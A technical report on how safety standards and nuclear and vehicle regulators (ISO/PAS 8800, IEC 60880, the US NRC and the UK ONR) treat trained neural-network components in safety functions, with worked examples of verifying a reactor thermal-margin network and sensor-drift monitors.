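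ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a non-binding format ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. Its central idea is that developers should build a safety case for the AI, with evidence from each stage of its life cycle.

Developers of a frozen model that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system derive its safety requirements from what the vehicle must do. Average accuracy is a poor requirement here because two models with the same overall error rate could differ greatly in safety. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second. If its camera takes 20 images a second, missing a pedestrian in one image reduces the available braking distance by about 0.7 metres, but missing the same pedestrian in 20 consecutive images reduces it by 14 metres. A useful requirement would limit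 consecutive misses at given distances and state the lighting and weather in which the limit applies.

The dataset has its own life cycle, as software does. Developers specify what the data must contain, design and collect the dataset, verify it against the specification, check that it suits its purpose, and maintain it as roads and vehicles change. For the braking system, the specification might call for wheelchair users, children partly hidden by parked cars, and people carrying large objects. The data specification partly replaces the written specification that a learned component lacks, although nobody can list every kind of pedestrian.

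The team then identifies how weaknesses in the model or data could lead to hazards on the road. If the dataset has few images of wet streets at night, for example, reflections might hide a pedestrian and the car might brake too late. The team can collect more data, add another sensor or restrict where the function operates, and must then check whether the change worked. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer watches for new hazards and distribution shift.

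ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers a much clearer process than the Machinery Regulation does. But it does not list acceptable error rates for each ASIL, so developers have to justify their own limits, and two assessors could still disagree about the same pedestrian detector.

### What existing certificates cover

Companies can truthfully advertise a "certified" AI product even when the certificate does not cover the learned behaviour. A hardware certificate covers the chip that runs the model, and a tool certificate covers software used in development, such as a compiler. A process certificate shows that a company has suitable working methods, but not that any particular model is safe.

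Nvidia's Xavier, a computer chip for automated driving, is an example of the first kind. In 2020 Nvidia reported that the German certifier TÜV SÜD had found the chip suitable for ASIL C with respect to random hardware failures and ASIL D with respect to systematic ones. The chip can run neural networks, but the assessment did not cover how well any network recognises pedestrians.

In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157, which sets binding requirements for automated lane keeping in countries that apply it. Drive Pilot could then take over driving on suitable motorways in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. The KBA approved a complete function that depends on recognising other road users, so its approval is closer to a certificate for learned behaviour than a chip rating is. However, the system combined cameras with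 radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and had backup steering and braking. The approval does not give an ASIL to any trained network or show how much of the safety argument depended on one.

Factory machinery does not yet have a comparable example under the new law. The notified bodies' guidance allows manufacturers to obtain certificates early, but not to use them until 20 January 2027. These certificates last at most five years. Approvals under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) indicate that affected products will need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

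Those minutes, the notified bodies' guidance sheets and Intertek's article name no learned safety function certified at any level. None of them is a product register, so this is weak evidence that no such certificate exists. A private certifier may have approved a learned function under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. To count as qualification of the learned part, a certificate for it would have to identify the frozen model and its version, the safety function, the conditions of use and the level achieved. It would also have to state clearly that the level still holds without a conventional device, such as a light curtain, doing the same job.

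## Could a learned component meet IEC 60880 in a reactor protection system?

A small frozen model could meet some but not all of the requirements of IEC 60880, the standard for the most important software in a nuclear plant. It runs in a fixed time, and engineers can control its versions like those of any other program. But there is no accepted way to show that it will behave correctly on untested inputs. The nuclear standards do not appear to forbid such a component, but there is no recognised way for its developer to comply with them. Regulators can still accept a justified alternative to a requirement.

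### Which standard applies

Nuclear engineers use the current edition of IEC 61226 (IEC, 2020) to categorise each function by its importance to safety, whatever technology performs it. The category determines the class of the system that performs the function, and therefore the rules for its software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software matches categories to standards as shown here. The examples are typical, but plants differ.

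| Category | Role of the function | Example | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Essential for preventing or limiting an accident | Tripping the reactor | IEC 60880 |
| B | Supports category A functions or makes them less likely to be needed | Lowering power automatically to avoid a trip | IEC 62138, chapter 6 |
| C | Has a supporting or indirect role | Detecting fires | IEC 62138, chapter 5 |

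One system can perform functions of several categories, and the highest category sets the requirements for the whole system. A model that only advised operators would therefore have to meet IEC 60880 if it ran in the same system as the reactor trip.

IEC 62138 is less strict than IEC 60880 but has a similar purpose, which is to reduce the chance that hidden software faults disable one system or several at once (IEC, 2019). Only some of its requirements apply to upgrades of existing plants, and each project must decide which ones at the start.

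IEC (2023) describes both software standards as the nuclear counterparts of Part 3 of IEC 61508. But they are separate from IEC 61508, so if its third edition admits class II components, the nuclear committee would still have to decide whether to do the same.

None of these standards is binding by itself. Six of the nine countries in the regulators' task force list IEC 60880 among the standards they use to assess safety systems. China, South Korea and Spain list other standards instead. The regulators in Belgium and Sweden do not impose a standard, and the safety demonstration has to justify the choice of standard.

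### A network that predicts a thermal margin

The water around a reactor's fuel rods carries heat away well while only small bubbles form on the metal. If a rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates it, and the metal can overheat. Engineers measure the margin with a ratio, the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

DNBR = heat flow at which the steam film would form ÷ actual heat flow

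If the film would form at 2.6 megawatts per square metre and the hottest spot is at 1.3, the ratio is 2. Suppose the reactor must trip before the ratio falls to 1.30.

No sensor measures this ratio, so a computer must calculate it from pressure, temperature, flow and power. Some protection systems already do this with simplified formulas, which need large allowances for error. A detailed simulation would be more accurate, but if it took a minute per case, it would be far too slow. Engineers might therefore train a network to imitate the simulation. IEC lists DNBR prediction among the nuclear uses of AI, but under reactor design, not plant protection.

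This network has ten inputs, two layers of 32 units each and one output, for a total of 1,441 parameters. It is frozen after training. The plant trips when the predicted ratio falls to 1.35, which allows for an error of 0.05.

### The network against each demand

IEC 60880 (IEC, 2006) is based on principles such as top-down design, modularity, verification of every phase, auditable documents and validation testing. The table applies the standard's main requirements to the network. The verdicts are inferences from those requirements and from the task force's common position, not rulings by a regulator.

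| Demand | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and unambiguous requirements | Needs reinterpretation | The simulation and the training data do part of the work of a written requirement |
| Simple structure | Needs reinterpretation | The program is a short loop, but the parameters have no separate meanings |
| Predictable timing | Can meet | Every prediction takes the same number of steps |
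| Predictable behaviour | No accepted means | The same input gives the same output, but the error at untested inputs is unknown |
| Independent verification | Needs reinterpretation | A separate team can test the network but has no readable design to review |
| Self-supervision | Can meet in part | The system can detect damaged parameters but not a plausible wrong answer |
| Controlled modification | Version control can meet it; impact analysis needs reinterpretation | Retraining can change every output |
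| Use of pre-existing software | Can meet for the arithmetic code; no accepted means for a bought-in trained network | Experience at another plant may not carry over |
| Defence against common-cause failure | Can meet only with a different kind of trip alongside | All four divisions would run the same network |

Timing is the easiest requirement to meet. Each prediction takes 1,376 multiplications, whatever the inputs. A slow processor that performs ten million multiplications a second, along with the additions, would finish in about 0.14 milliseconds. The program needs no interrupts and only a fixed amount of memory, so its timing is easier to predict than that of much conventional software.

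IEC (2006) devotes a clause to self-supervision, in which a system checks itself for faults while running. The parameters fit in less than six kilobytes, and the computer can check them against a stored checksum many times a minute. It can also run a few standard cases to confirm that the answers have not changed. These checks would catch a failing memory chip but not a mistake the network learned in training, because the checksum and the standard answers would both come from the flawed network.

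### Requirements expressed as data

Unlike the camera network that watches a press, this network has a reference for comparison, because its developers can run the simulation for any set of inputs. They can therefore require the network's answer to be within 0.05 of the simulation's over stated ranges of pressure, temperature, flow and power. This requirement is still unusual, because the network can meet it and still be unsafe if the simulation is wrong about some state of the core.

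The task force's definition of software includes all data that determine how the system carries out its calculations, so a developer could not qualify only the short loop and treat the 1,441 parameters as settings.

Another of its positions requires software that generates parameters for a safety system to be in at least the same safety class as the system that uses them, unless someone checks the parameters independently by a diverse method or shows that the generating software cannot corrupt them. The clause gives calibration data as an example. On a plain reading, it would also cover the program that trains the network, which is likely to be a large general-purpose library not developed to nuclear standards.

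An engineer can check a calibration constant by recalculating it another way. That does not work for trained parameters, because a second training run would produce a different set that might be equally good. The sensible reinterpretation is to check the network's predictions against the simulation's, but the whole argument then depends on how thorough that comparison is.

Verifying each phase is also difficult. In a conventional project, reviewers compare the design with the requirements, then the code with the design. Training goes from data to finished parameters in one step, with no design in between. *Verification strategy for artificial intelligence components in nuclear plant instrumentation and control* (Park, Kim and Koo, 2023) reports that engineers and regulators are worried about missing documentation and a lack of suitable verification methods. Reviewers could still check the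 dataset, the training settings and the test plan separately. IEC 60880 was written for projects that have a design to review, and whether these checks together are worth as much as a design review is a matter of judgement.

Modification is easier to manage because developers can keep the data, the training program and the parameters under version control. The main burden is repeating the full set of tests after every retraining, and a plant may need to retrain whenever it changes its fuel design.

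### Behaviour between the tests

The largest gap concerns inputs that nobody tested. Suppose the network's estimate is 0.20 too high at some unusual combination of low flow and uneven power. It would then output 1.40 when the true ratio was 1.20, and the reactor would not trip.

Mathematical proof can help with some of this, as it could for the 513-parameter trip network. For example, software tools can often prove that raising the power while holding everything else constant never raises the predicted ratio. They cannot easily prove that the network agrees with the simulation, because the simulation is a long program rather than a formula the tools can handle.

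Another approach is to limit how much the network's error can grow between tests. If only pressure varies, and engineers can show that the simulation's answer and the network's each change by at most 0.02 per bar, the gap between the two can grow by at most 0.04 per bar. With a test every 2 bar, no pressure is more than 1 bar from a tested one, so an error of 0.01 at the tests could reach at most 0.05 between them. The argument is sound but scales badly. Testing 20 values of each of the ten inputs in every combination would take 20^10, or about 10 trillion, simulation runs, which at a minute each is roughly 19 million years of computing. Many of the combinations could never occur in a real core, but engineers would need a separate argument to show which ones.

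The task force allows the safety demonstration to claim either that the system has no behaviours unanticipated by its specification, or that the plant will detect any such behaviour and limit its consequences. The second claim would suit a learned component better, since a conventional monitor could detect the behaviour. However, software inside a safety system that detects the system's failures belongs to the same class as the system, so the monitor would also have to meet IEC 60880.

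The task force also requires developers to take account of evidence against their claims, including failed tests. This matters more than usual with machine learning because developers often train many networks and keep the best. If 19 of 20 training runs exceeded the error limit, a regulator would have good reason to ask about them, because the twentieth may have passed partly by luck.

### Bought-in software and shared failures

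The arithmetic code is short enough for the developers to write themselves. If they buy it, they can assess it like any other pre-existing software. *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022), for example, says the regulator's initial expectation is source code analysis for bought-in devices in the two higher safety classes.

For a trained network from another supplier, such an analysis would cover the loop but not the learned behaviour. The task force accepts that convincing operating experience can support the case for pre-existing software. But ten years of good performance in one reactor is weak evidence for another with different fuel, and if the network predicts a rare condition, that condition may never have occurred in those ten years.

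The usual defence against common-cause failure is a second, different trip, such as one on high pressure. This works only if the second trip would respond in time to the same accidents. A dropped control rod, for example, can distort the power in one part of the core without much effect on pressure. If the network were the only automatic protection against such an event, the plant would have no defence against a shared fault in the network.

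### How much could a regulator relax?

Under the task force's common position, every "shall" in IEC 60880 applies to safety systems, but compliance in software development may mean meeting most of a standard and justifying an acceptable alternative for the rest. A developer could therefore acknowledge that the network has no readable design and argue that other evidence makes up for it.

Most members of the task force also support a more specific exception, though not all necessarily apply it. If the required reliability is low, for example a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0.1 and 0.01, regulators can relax certain requirements of IEC 60880 even for a safety system. The task force gives the example of detectors for airborne radiation that seal off the containment building if the main protection system has missed a coolant leak.

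A learned component would fit best as a backup to a conventional trip. The task force says the relaxations should cover only matters that affect the software's behaviour indirectly, such as documentation, the independence of the verification team, the validation of development tools and the traceability of safety functions in specifications. Traceability and tools are two of the network's weak points, so relaxing those requirements would help. But the task force also says that requirements on common-cause failure and the quality of specifications must not be relaxed without careful thought about the consequences. The doubts about untested inputs would remain, although a pfd of 0.01 is much easier to support with tests than 0.0001.

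Whichever route the developer takes, the regulator and the plant's operator must agree at the start of the project on what evidence will count. For a network, it would make sense to fix the error limit and the test cases before training starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

### What the nuclear committee has done about AI

IEC subcommittee 45A, which writes the nuclear standards discussed here, is replacing the 2006 edition of IEC 60880 with a joint standard with the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. DIN (2025) lists a German and English draft from October 2025. The IEC registered the final text for formal approval on 13 January 2026 but still lists the standard as in development (IEC, 2026). IEC 63413, a new standard on qualifying control platforms, refers to the 2006 edition (IEC, 2026).

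The new edition is unlikely to settle the matter, because none of its stated aims mentions AI. The aims are to catch up with software engineering, align with guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency and with related standards, and review the existing requirements.

The subcommittee's 2018 standard on wireless devices, IEC 62988, allows them for category C functions and explicitly excludes them from categories A and B, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *WG 9*. The subcommittee's main publication on AI, IEC TR 63468, contains no such ban. It is a 2023 technical report with no requirements. It concentrates on uses unrelated to safety, on the grounds that AI is still evolving and nuclear regulators have not yet established a framework for it. But IEC adds that this does not necessarily rule out safety applications where the technology and the regulations support them.

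The report also recommended a dedicated working group and a series of AI standards. Progress since then looks modest. In December 2025, IEC (2025) published an updated map of the subcommittee's standards, which mentions new publications on AI but does not make AI one of its 12 topic areas. IEC's more recent *New Work Item Proposal* is for a technical specification on explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a model gave a certain output. Its proposed scope excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety (categories A, B and C). The specification could cover a model that schedules routine maintenance, but it would set no requirements for a thermal-margin trip.

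## How does the US nuclear regulator treat learned components?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews learned components under the rules it applies to any digital safety system. Research it commissioned found in 2024 that its regulations could accommodate most uses of AI, but applicants still lack guidance on what evidence would satisfy those regulations. In the closest precedent, in 2000, the NRC accepted the general idea of using software, possibly a trained model, to help decide which safety sensors to recalibrate, but it did not review the model itself.

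### Rules for any digital safety system

The NRC's requirements depend on what the software is for, as Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues explain in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (2021), a study from Idaho National Laboratory. The hardware and software of a safety-related system, which the plant relies on in an accident, must follow the NRC's quality assurance rules. The reactor trip is one such system. Other systems mainly have to avoid interfering with the safety-related ones, though a plant may apply extra quality checks to a system that matters to overall risk.

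Five documents do most of the work for a safety-related digital system.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Binding regulation | Quality assurance for design, purchasing, testing and records |
| IEEE 603 | Binding where NRC regulations incorporate it | Minimum design criteria for safety systems |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Industry standard | Additional criteria for computers in safety systems |
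| Regulatory Guide 1.152 | Guidance | The NRC's endorsement of IEEE 7-4.3.2, with some exceptions |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | Common-cause failure in digital systems |

An applicant can depart from the guidance by showing another way to meet the regulations.

None of these documents prohibits neural networks, but some of their ordinary requirements are hard for a neural network to meet. IEEE 603, for example, requires a documented method for calculating the margin between a safety limit and the setpoint that protects it. Engineers can calculate this margin for a pressure transmitter from calibration records, but for the thermal-margin network in the previous section, it would have to cover the network's unknown errors on untested inputs.

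Branch Technical Position 7-19 covers the possibility that a hidden design fault could disable all the redundant divisions at once. The applicant can address this by adding a different kind of backup or by showing that the plant would stay within acceptable limits if the system failed. Since 2023 the NRC has also allowed applicants to use the plant's risk analysis to argue for less protection where the risk is low. If a device is simple enough, the applicant can instead test it so thoroughly that a hidden fault is no longer a concern. Such testing would not work for the thermal-margin network because it has too many combinations of inputs.

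These requirements may be changing. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. Anyone preparing an application now should check the current text of each rule, including the quality assurance requirements.

### Two networks can share one fault

A developer might try to deal with common-cause failure by buying networks from two suppliers and comparing their outputs. The Idaho study, which is research rather than regulatory guidance, explains why this may not work. It considers using computer vision to read analogue gauges from camera images and to watch for fires in place of a person. To make the analysis demanding, it assumes that the vision system replaces safety-related or risk-significant equipment.

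Developers often train vision systems on open-source image collections, and Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that it is not always possible to tell how much these collections overlap. Two suppliers may therefore have used many of the same images without knowing it. Their networks could seem diverse, because separate teams built them to different designs, and still make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each network misreads 1 gauge in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each network's errors come from a flaw in the shared images, such as a lack of gauges with glare, both will be wrong about 1 time in 200, or about 50 times as often as the developer claimed.

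The same overlap can distort the test results. Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images, of which 300 were also in its training data. If it gets all 300 right and misreads 35 of the other 700, its measured error rate is 3.5%, but its error rate on new images is 5%. The gap is wider when the network has memorised more of the test set.

Keeping records of where every image came from would help, as would training one of the networks only on photographs taken for that purpose. The two networks could still share a weakness for other reasons, for instance because gauges in poor light are hard to read with any camera. Pairing the network with something that doesn't use images, such as a heat detector for the fire watch, would give a stronger argument against common-cause failure.

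### The 2024 gap assessment

The NRC began a review of its own rules in June 2023. It commissioned the work from the Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, and published the report in October 2024. The contractor examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. The NRC summarises the conclusion as a framework that is "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clarification. (This and other NRC web pages now use the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires the change, which does not imply anything about how capable a system is.)

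For each guide, the contractor asked whether AI could be used within its scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the result. The contractor found possible gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the eight categories of gap.

| Category | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that people carry out tasks that AI could perform |
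| Special computations | Guides generally do not explain how to evaluate calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may need to cover AI malfunctions and fail-safe design |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in the control room, who might no longer be there |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do the routine checks; this category contains the most guides |
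| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides are adequate but may need a supplement |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should train for if AI takes over some controls |

The contractor also found a few regulations that conflict with AI more directly. Rules on modelling a reactor's emergency cooling and the fracture toughness of its materials call for physics-based models with particular attributes. A network that had only learned to predict fuel temperatures after a pipe break would not meet such a rule, however accurate it was.

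This assessment does not show that most learned components could pass a review. NRC regulations often state what a system must achieve and leave the method open. The rule that protection systems must be highly reliable, for example, does not exclude a neural network, but the developer still has to demonstrate the reliability. The assessment was also a screening exercise, not a trial application. Its task order, the NRC's *Regulatory Framework Applicability Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, capped the work at $145,095.

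The more useful part is the list of what is missing. Of the contractor's six recommendations, four were to write guidance, on these subjects:

- the quality of data used for machine learning
- systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events
- fail-safe design and the detection of failures in safety systems
- testing and documentation for AI computations and predictions

The other two were to look at the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme on a technology the nuclear industry is likely to use. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models. At the same workshop, companies asked for regulatory "sandboxes" where they could work through safety uses of AI with the NRC.

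### Guidance instead of a new rule

An NRC working group then considered what to do with the recommendations. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, September 2025) presents the group's nine options.

| Option | Working group's view |
|---|---|
| Publish a NUREG (a technical report) | Preferred |
| Publish a research information letter | Preferred |
| Issue interim guidance for NRC staff | Preferred |
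| Write a desk guide for NRC staff | Preferred |
| Write one regulatory guide for all uses of AI | Preferred |
| Revise existing guides one by one | Less desirable |
| Rely on consensus AI standards | Less desirable |
| Keep the status quo | Less desirable |
| Start a new rulemaking | Less desirable |

None of the preferred options would create binding requirements. Only the rulemaking would do so directly.

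The working group's general reason for disfavouring the last four options was the known uses of AI in the nuclear sector and the maturity of the technology there. Its other findings help explain two of the choices. The gap assessment found that AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps, so relying on them would leave much of the problem unsolved. Dennis notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete, which is a good argument against the status quo. The case against rulemaking is presumably that few existing rules stand in the way and that a new one could soon be out of date.

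The working group recommended that each subject area choose the kind of guidance that suits it, starting with near-term uses such as equipment monitoring and cybersecurity. This makes some sense because the applicable regulations depend on the specific use, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* notes. AI that schedules maintenance may face quite different requirements from AI that helps design a reactor. But data quality and rare events matter in almost every area, and separate documents could treat them inconsistently. One general guide, with supplements for particular uses, would also avoid some duplication.

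The NRC does not appear to have published a general guide since then. In March 2026 its staff and two national laboratories discussed a draft report on a mock review of a learned component, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC has also published joint principles with the British and Canadian regulators and sponsored a pump-monitoring experiment, which Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*.

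The workshop on 15 September 2026 covered the NRC's internal uses of AI and progress on regulatory questions. The NRC announced it as an information meeting with questions, so it was not a forum for adopting new requirements. The NRC listed the workshop among its AI accomplishments in early November 2026, along with a steering committee and a strategic plan, but the list included no guidance for applicants.

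### The precedent from 2000

The working group named two older documents as useful for reviewing modern AI. Both concern deciding when to recalibrate a sensor.

US nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated all their redundant safety sensors at every refuelling. A technician feeds each instrument a series of known signals and adjusts it if its readings are off. According to the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a contractor's report from 2006, less than 5% of instruments need any correction. Unnecessary calibration costs money, exposes workers to radiation and can itself introduce errors.

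In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, asked the NRC to approve a different method. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints the resulting safety evaluation, dated 24 July 2000. Under the proposal, a computer would compare each sensor's reading with an estimate of the true value. At each refuelling, technicians would calibrate any sensor that seemed to have drifted, plus at least one from each redundant group. In a group of four, they would calibrate every sensor within four fuel cycles, or eight years at most.

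EPRI described two ways to produce the estimate. The first averages the redundant sensors' readings, excluding any outliers. The second, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), uses a model learned entirely from training data. MSET compares the current readings of many sensors with those in its training data and estimates what each sensor should show. A statistical test then checks whether the difference between the estimate and the reading is abnormal.

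In a simplified example, a pressure transmitter reads 2,247 psi when the estimate is 2,235 psi, a difference of 12 psi. The plant might have set limits of 10 and 20 psi for this difference. Below 10, nobody needs to act. Between 10 and 20, technicians calibrate the transmitter at the next refuelling, and above 20 the plant declares it inoperable at once. This transmitter therefore stays in use and is scheduled for calibration.

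The monitor would collect data through a temporary connection, and a separate computer would analyse it every three months. The monitor would have no part in tripping the reactor, but a mistake could still affect safety, because a transmitter with undetected drift might cause the reactor to trip too late.

### Why the NRC accepted the idea

The staff compared the proposal with traditional calibration and would accept it if it worked at least as well, or if any loss of safety was insignificant and outweighed by the advantages.

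The staff found four weaknesses. The estimate was less accurate than a technician's test signal, and nobody could trace its accuracy back to national measurement standards. Technicians would inspect the instruments less often. The monitor would check each sensor only at the plant's normal operating point. A transmitter might read correctly at the normal 2,235 psi but 20 psi low at a true pressure of 2,385 psi, where the reactor should trip, so the trip would come late.

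In response, EPRI cited its analysis of about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants, which found that drift was random, with no sign that redundant transmitters tended to drift together. It proposed an extra allowance to account for checking at only one operating point. Frequent monitoring could also catch a fault months before the next refuelling, whereas the traditional method gave no such warning. The staff agreed that the new method, taken as a whole, gave greater assurance over a full operating cycle.

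However, it approved only the concept. The staff reviewed neither the averaging method nor MSET, and left the choice of algorithm to each plant. A plant that wanted to calibrate less often would need a licence amendment and have to address all applicable requirements from a list of 14.

| Requirements | Subject | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | Errors in the estimate | Put bounds on all uncertainties, distinguish sensor drift from real changes in the plant, and allow for checking at one operating point |
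| 2, 10 | Limits of use | Normally exclude sensors that always read near the top or bottom of their range, and keep other defences against sensor failure |
| 5–9 | Limits for action | Set thresholds that are consistent with the plant's safety analysis and trip setpoints |
| 11 | Separation | Isolate the monitor from the safety equipment |
| 12, 13 | Quality | Apply Appendix B to the design work, verify and validate the software, and control its versions |
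| 14 | Functional test | Test all applicable features with known signals before first use and before each scheduled check |

Some of these requirements are demanding. For instance, when the monitor classifies a sensor as acceptable, there must be high statistical confidence (the "95%/95%" level) that the sensor's drift is within the amount assumed in the setpoint calculation. Appendix B applies to the monitor's design even though the monitor is not safety-related equipment.

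The requirements limit the size of the model's errors and control what the plant does with its output, but they do not mention training data or control how the model learned. This was reasonable in an evaluation that did not specify an algorithm, but it makes the precedent little help with the questions about data on which a modern application might depend.

### The learned models behind the concept

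The 2006 report partly filled this gap. The NRC commissioned it from the University of Tennessee so that reviewers would have the technical details when a plant applied. It is not binding, and its foreword warns that the NRC does not endorse any of the methods.

Besides MSET, the report covers two other ways of modelling sensors that measure different but related things. One is a statistical technique called non-linear partial least squares, and the other is an auto-associative neural network, which learns to reproduce its own inputs after passing them through a narrow middle layer. That layer has too few units to copy every reading separately, so the network has to learn how the readings depend on one another. When one sensor drifts, its reading should stop matching the network's reconstruction.

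Such models can detect some drift that averaging misses. If all four pressure transmitters drift upwards together, their average drifts too, and comparing them shows nothing wrong. A model that also uses temperature and flow could show that the pressures no longer fit the other readings. The NRC report says these models seemed to be preferred for this reason.

Unlike averaging, learned models also assume that the training data is free of errors and covers the range in which the plant will operate. If a transmitter had already drifted when the plant collected the data, the model would learn the wrong reading as normal. If the plant later ran at a higher power than the data covered, the model might take healthy sensors for faulty ones or miss real drift. An applicant would have to show that these assumptions hold, or work out the effect when they don't.

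### Little use in practice

Despite the approval, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's 2012 *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* found that no US plant had yet received the necessary licence amendment. The 14 requirements may have discouraged applicants, but there was also a commercial reason. An EPRI manager told Nuclear Engineering International, for its article *The Sizewell B experience*, that most US plants would see a fairly low return because they had too few redundant instruments. Sizewell B in England had two to three times as many as an average US plant.

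The NRC approved another monitoring method for safety-related pressure, level and flow transmitters in August 2021, according to its developer, AMS. AMS says the method can extend calibration intervals to 12 or more operating cycles. The company does not describe the method as machine learning in its announcement, so the approval is not clear evidence that the NRC has accepted a learned model.

In July 2025 the PWR Owners Group (2025), which represents operators of pressurized-water reactors, sent the NRC Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), which compares several methods of monitoring instruments. Westinghouse trained a pattern-recognition model on healthy data from four water-level transmitters in a steam generator, then tested it on a period when one of them drifted. The model's predictions stayed accurate, and the gap between the predictions and the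 transmitter's readings revealed the fault. A simple average did badly because the faulty transmitter happened to drift towards the average, which made it appear to be improving.

This example illustrates well what a learned model can add, but it covers a single failure, and Westinghouse chose it. Most of the comparison with a simpler method is also withheld from the public version. The simpler method, an average corrected for each transmitter's usual offset, also learns from data, but only one number per transmitter, which a reviewer could check by hand. If it detects drift equally well, a plant would have little reason to choose the pattern-recognition model and take on a harder review.

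## How does the UK nuclear regulator treat learned components?

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not prescribe how to qualify software. The company that holds the site licence must make its own safety case, and ONR's inspectors decide whether it is good enough. This leaves room in principle for learned components, but consultants working for ONR concluded in March 2026 that such components can currently match the reliability of conventional software only in the simplest uses. In most cases, a licensee would therefore have to show that the plant stays safe when the component is wrong.

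### The licensee makes the case

ONR publishes Safety Assessment Principles for its inspectors, along with more detailed guides on particular subjects. Its guide on software is *Computer Based Safety Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-046, Issue 7, December 2023). Issue 7 made no technical changes to the previous issue, and its main text does not mention machine learning. The guide advises inspectors and does not bind licensees directly. Licensees are bound by the conditions of their site licence, which cover matters such as safety documents and changes to the plant. ONR scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026, so licensees should check for a newer issue before relying on this one.

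A licensee that cannot fully comply with a standard may justify another approach by showing that it still meets the safety objectives. The general test is whether risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would take money, time or trouble far out of proportion to the benefit.

This flexibility leaves licensees with much to justify. ONR expects them to justify using a computer in a safety system at all, because complexity makes safety harder to demonstrate. An earlier study by the consultancy Adelard for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (Bloomfield, Burd and colleagues, 2021), adds that the safety case for a learned component should explain why a simpler system could not do the same job.

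Licensees must also understand what their safety systems can and cannot do, even if a supplier built them. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that this will usually require a full explanation of how a model reaches its outputs. They point out that people can already claim to understand a safety case without following the details of its mathematical models of metal fracture.

### The two legs

Where safety depends heavily on software, ONR asks for two kinds of evidence, which it calls legs. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from specification to the finished system. The second, independent confidence building, is a thorough check of the finished software by people independent of its suppliers.

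The table applies both legs to the thermal-margin network, which imitates a reactor simulation. The last two columns are inferences from the guide, not ONR rulings.

| Leg | What ONR asks for | What the developers could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production excellence | Design practice that follows accepted standards | Records of the data, training settings and model versions | An accepted standard for training |
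| Production excellence | A modern quality management system | The same procedures as for any software | Little |
| Production excellence | Tests of every function, by people outside the design team | Comparisons with the simulation on cases not used in training | Assurance about inputs between the tests |
| Independent confidence building | A searching analysis of the final product | Analysis of the arithmetic code, fresh tests and proofs of a few properties | An analysis of what the parameters do together |
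| Independent confidence building | A check that production carried out the design intent | A review of the simulation, the dataset and the training records | A link from the intent to the parameters |
| Independent confidence building | An independent assessment of the test programme | A second team's review of how the developers chose the test cases | Proof that the cases cover all relevant states of the core |

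The first leg has two problems. AI development is experimental and varies from project to project, so good practice is hard to define, and any definition may soon be outdated. Adelard argues that even an agreed standard might not help much, because training lacks the separate stages at which conventional developers catch faults from earlier ones.

ONR lets developers address weaknesses in production through compensating activities aimed at each weakness. For example, they might run extra tests because nobody could review the network's design. If the independent team later uses the same technique, it must do so in a suitably different way. This matters for a learned component because testing is often the only way to examine what it has learned. The developers and the independent team could end up relying on much the same evidence, unless the independent team does something like comparing the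 network with a different simulation program.

### When the independent team finds errors

Independent confidence building starts only once the manufacturer has finished its own checks. If the independent work reveals a significant number of faults, ONR expects the licensee to have them fixed, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

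This rule is hard to apply to a model that everyone expects to be wrong occasionally. Suppose an independent team tries 10,000 new cases and finds 12 in which the network's error exceeds the permitted 0.05. Twelve separate faults in a conventional program would suggest careless work, but here they may just reflect an error rate of about 0.1% that the network's developers already knew about. Retraining the network to remove these errors could also create others. The licensee and ONR would therefore need to agree an acceptable error rate before the checks begin.

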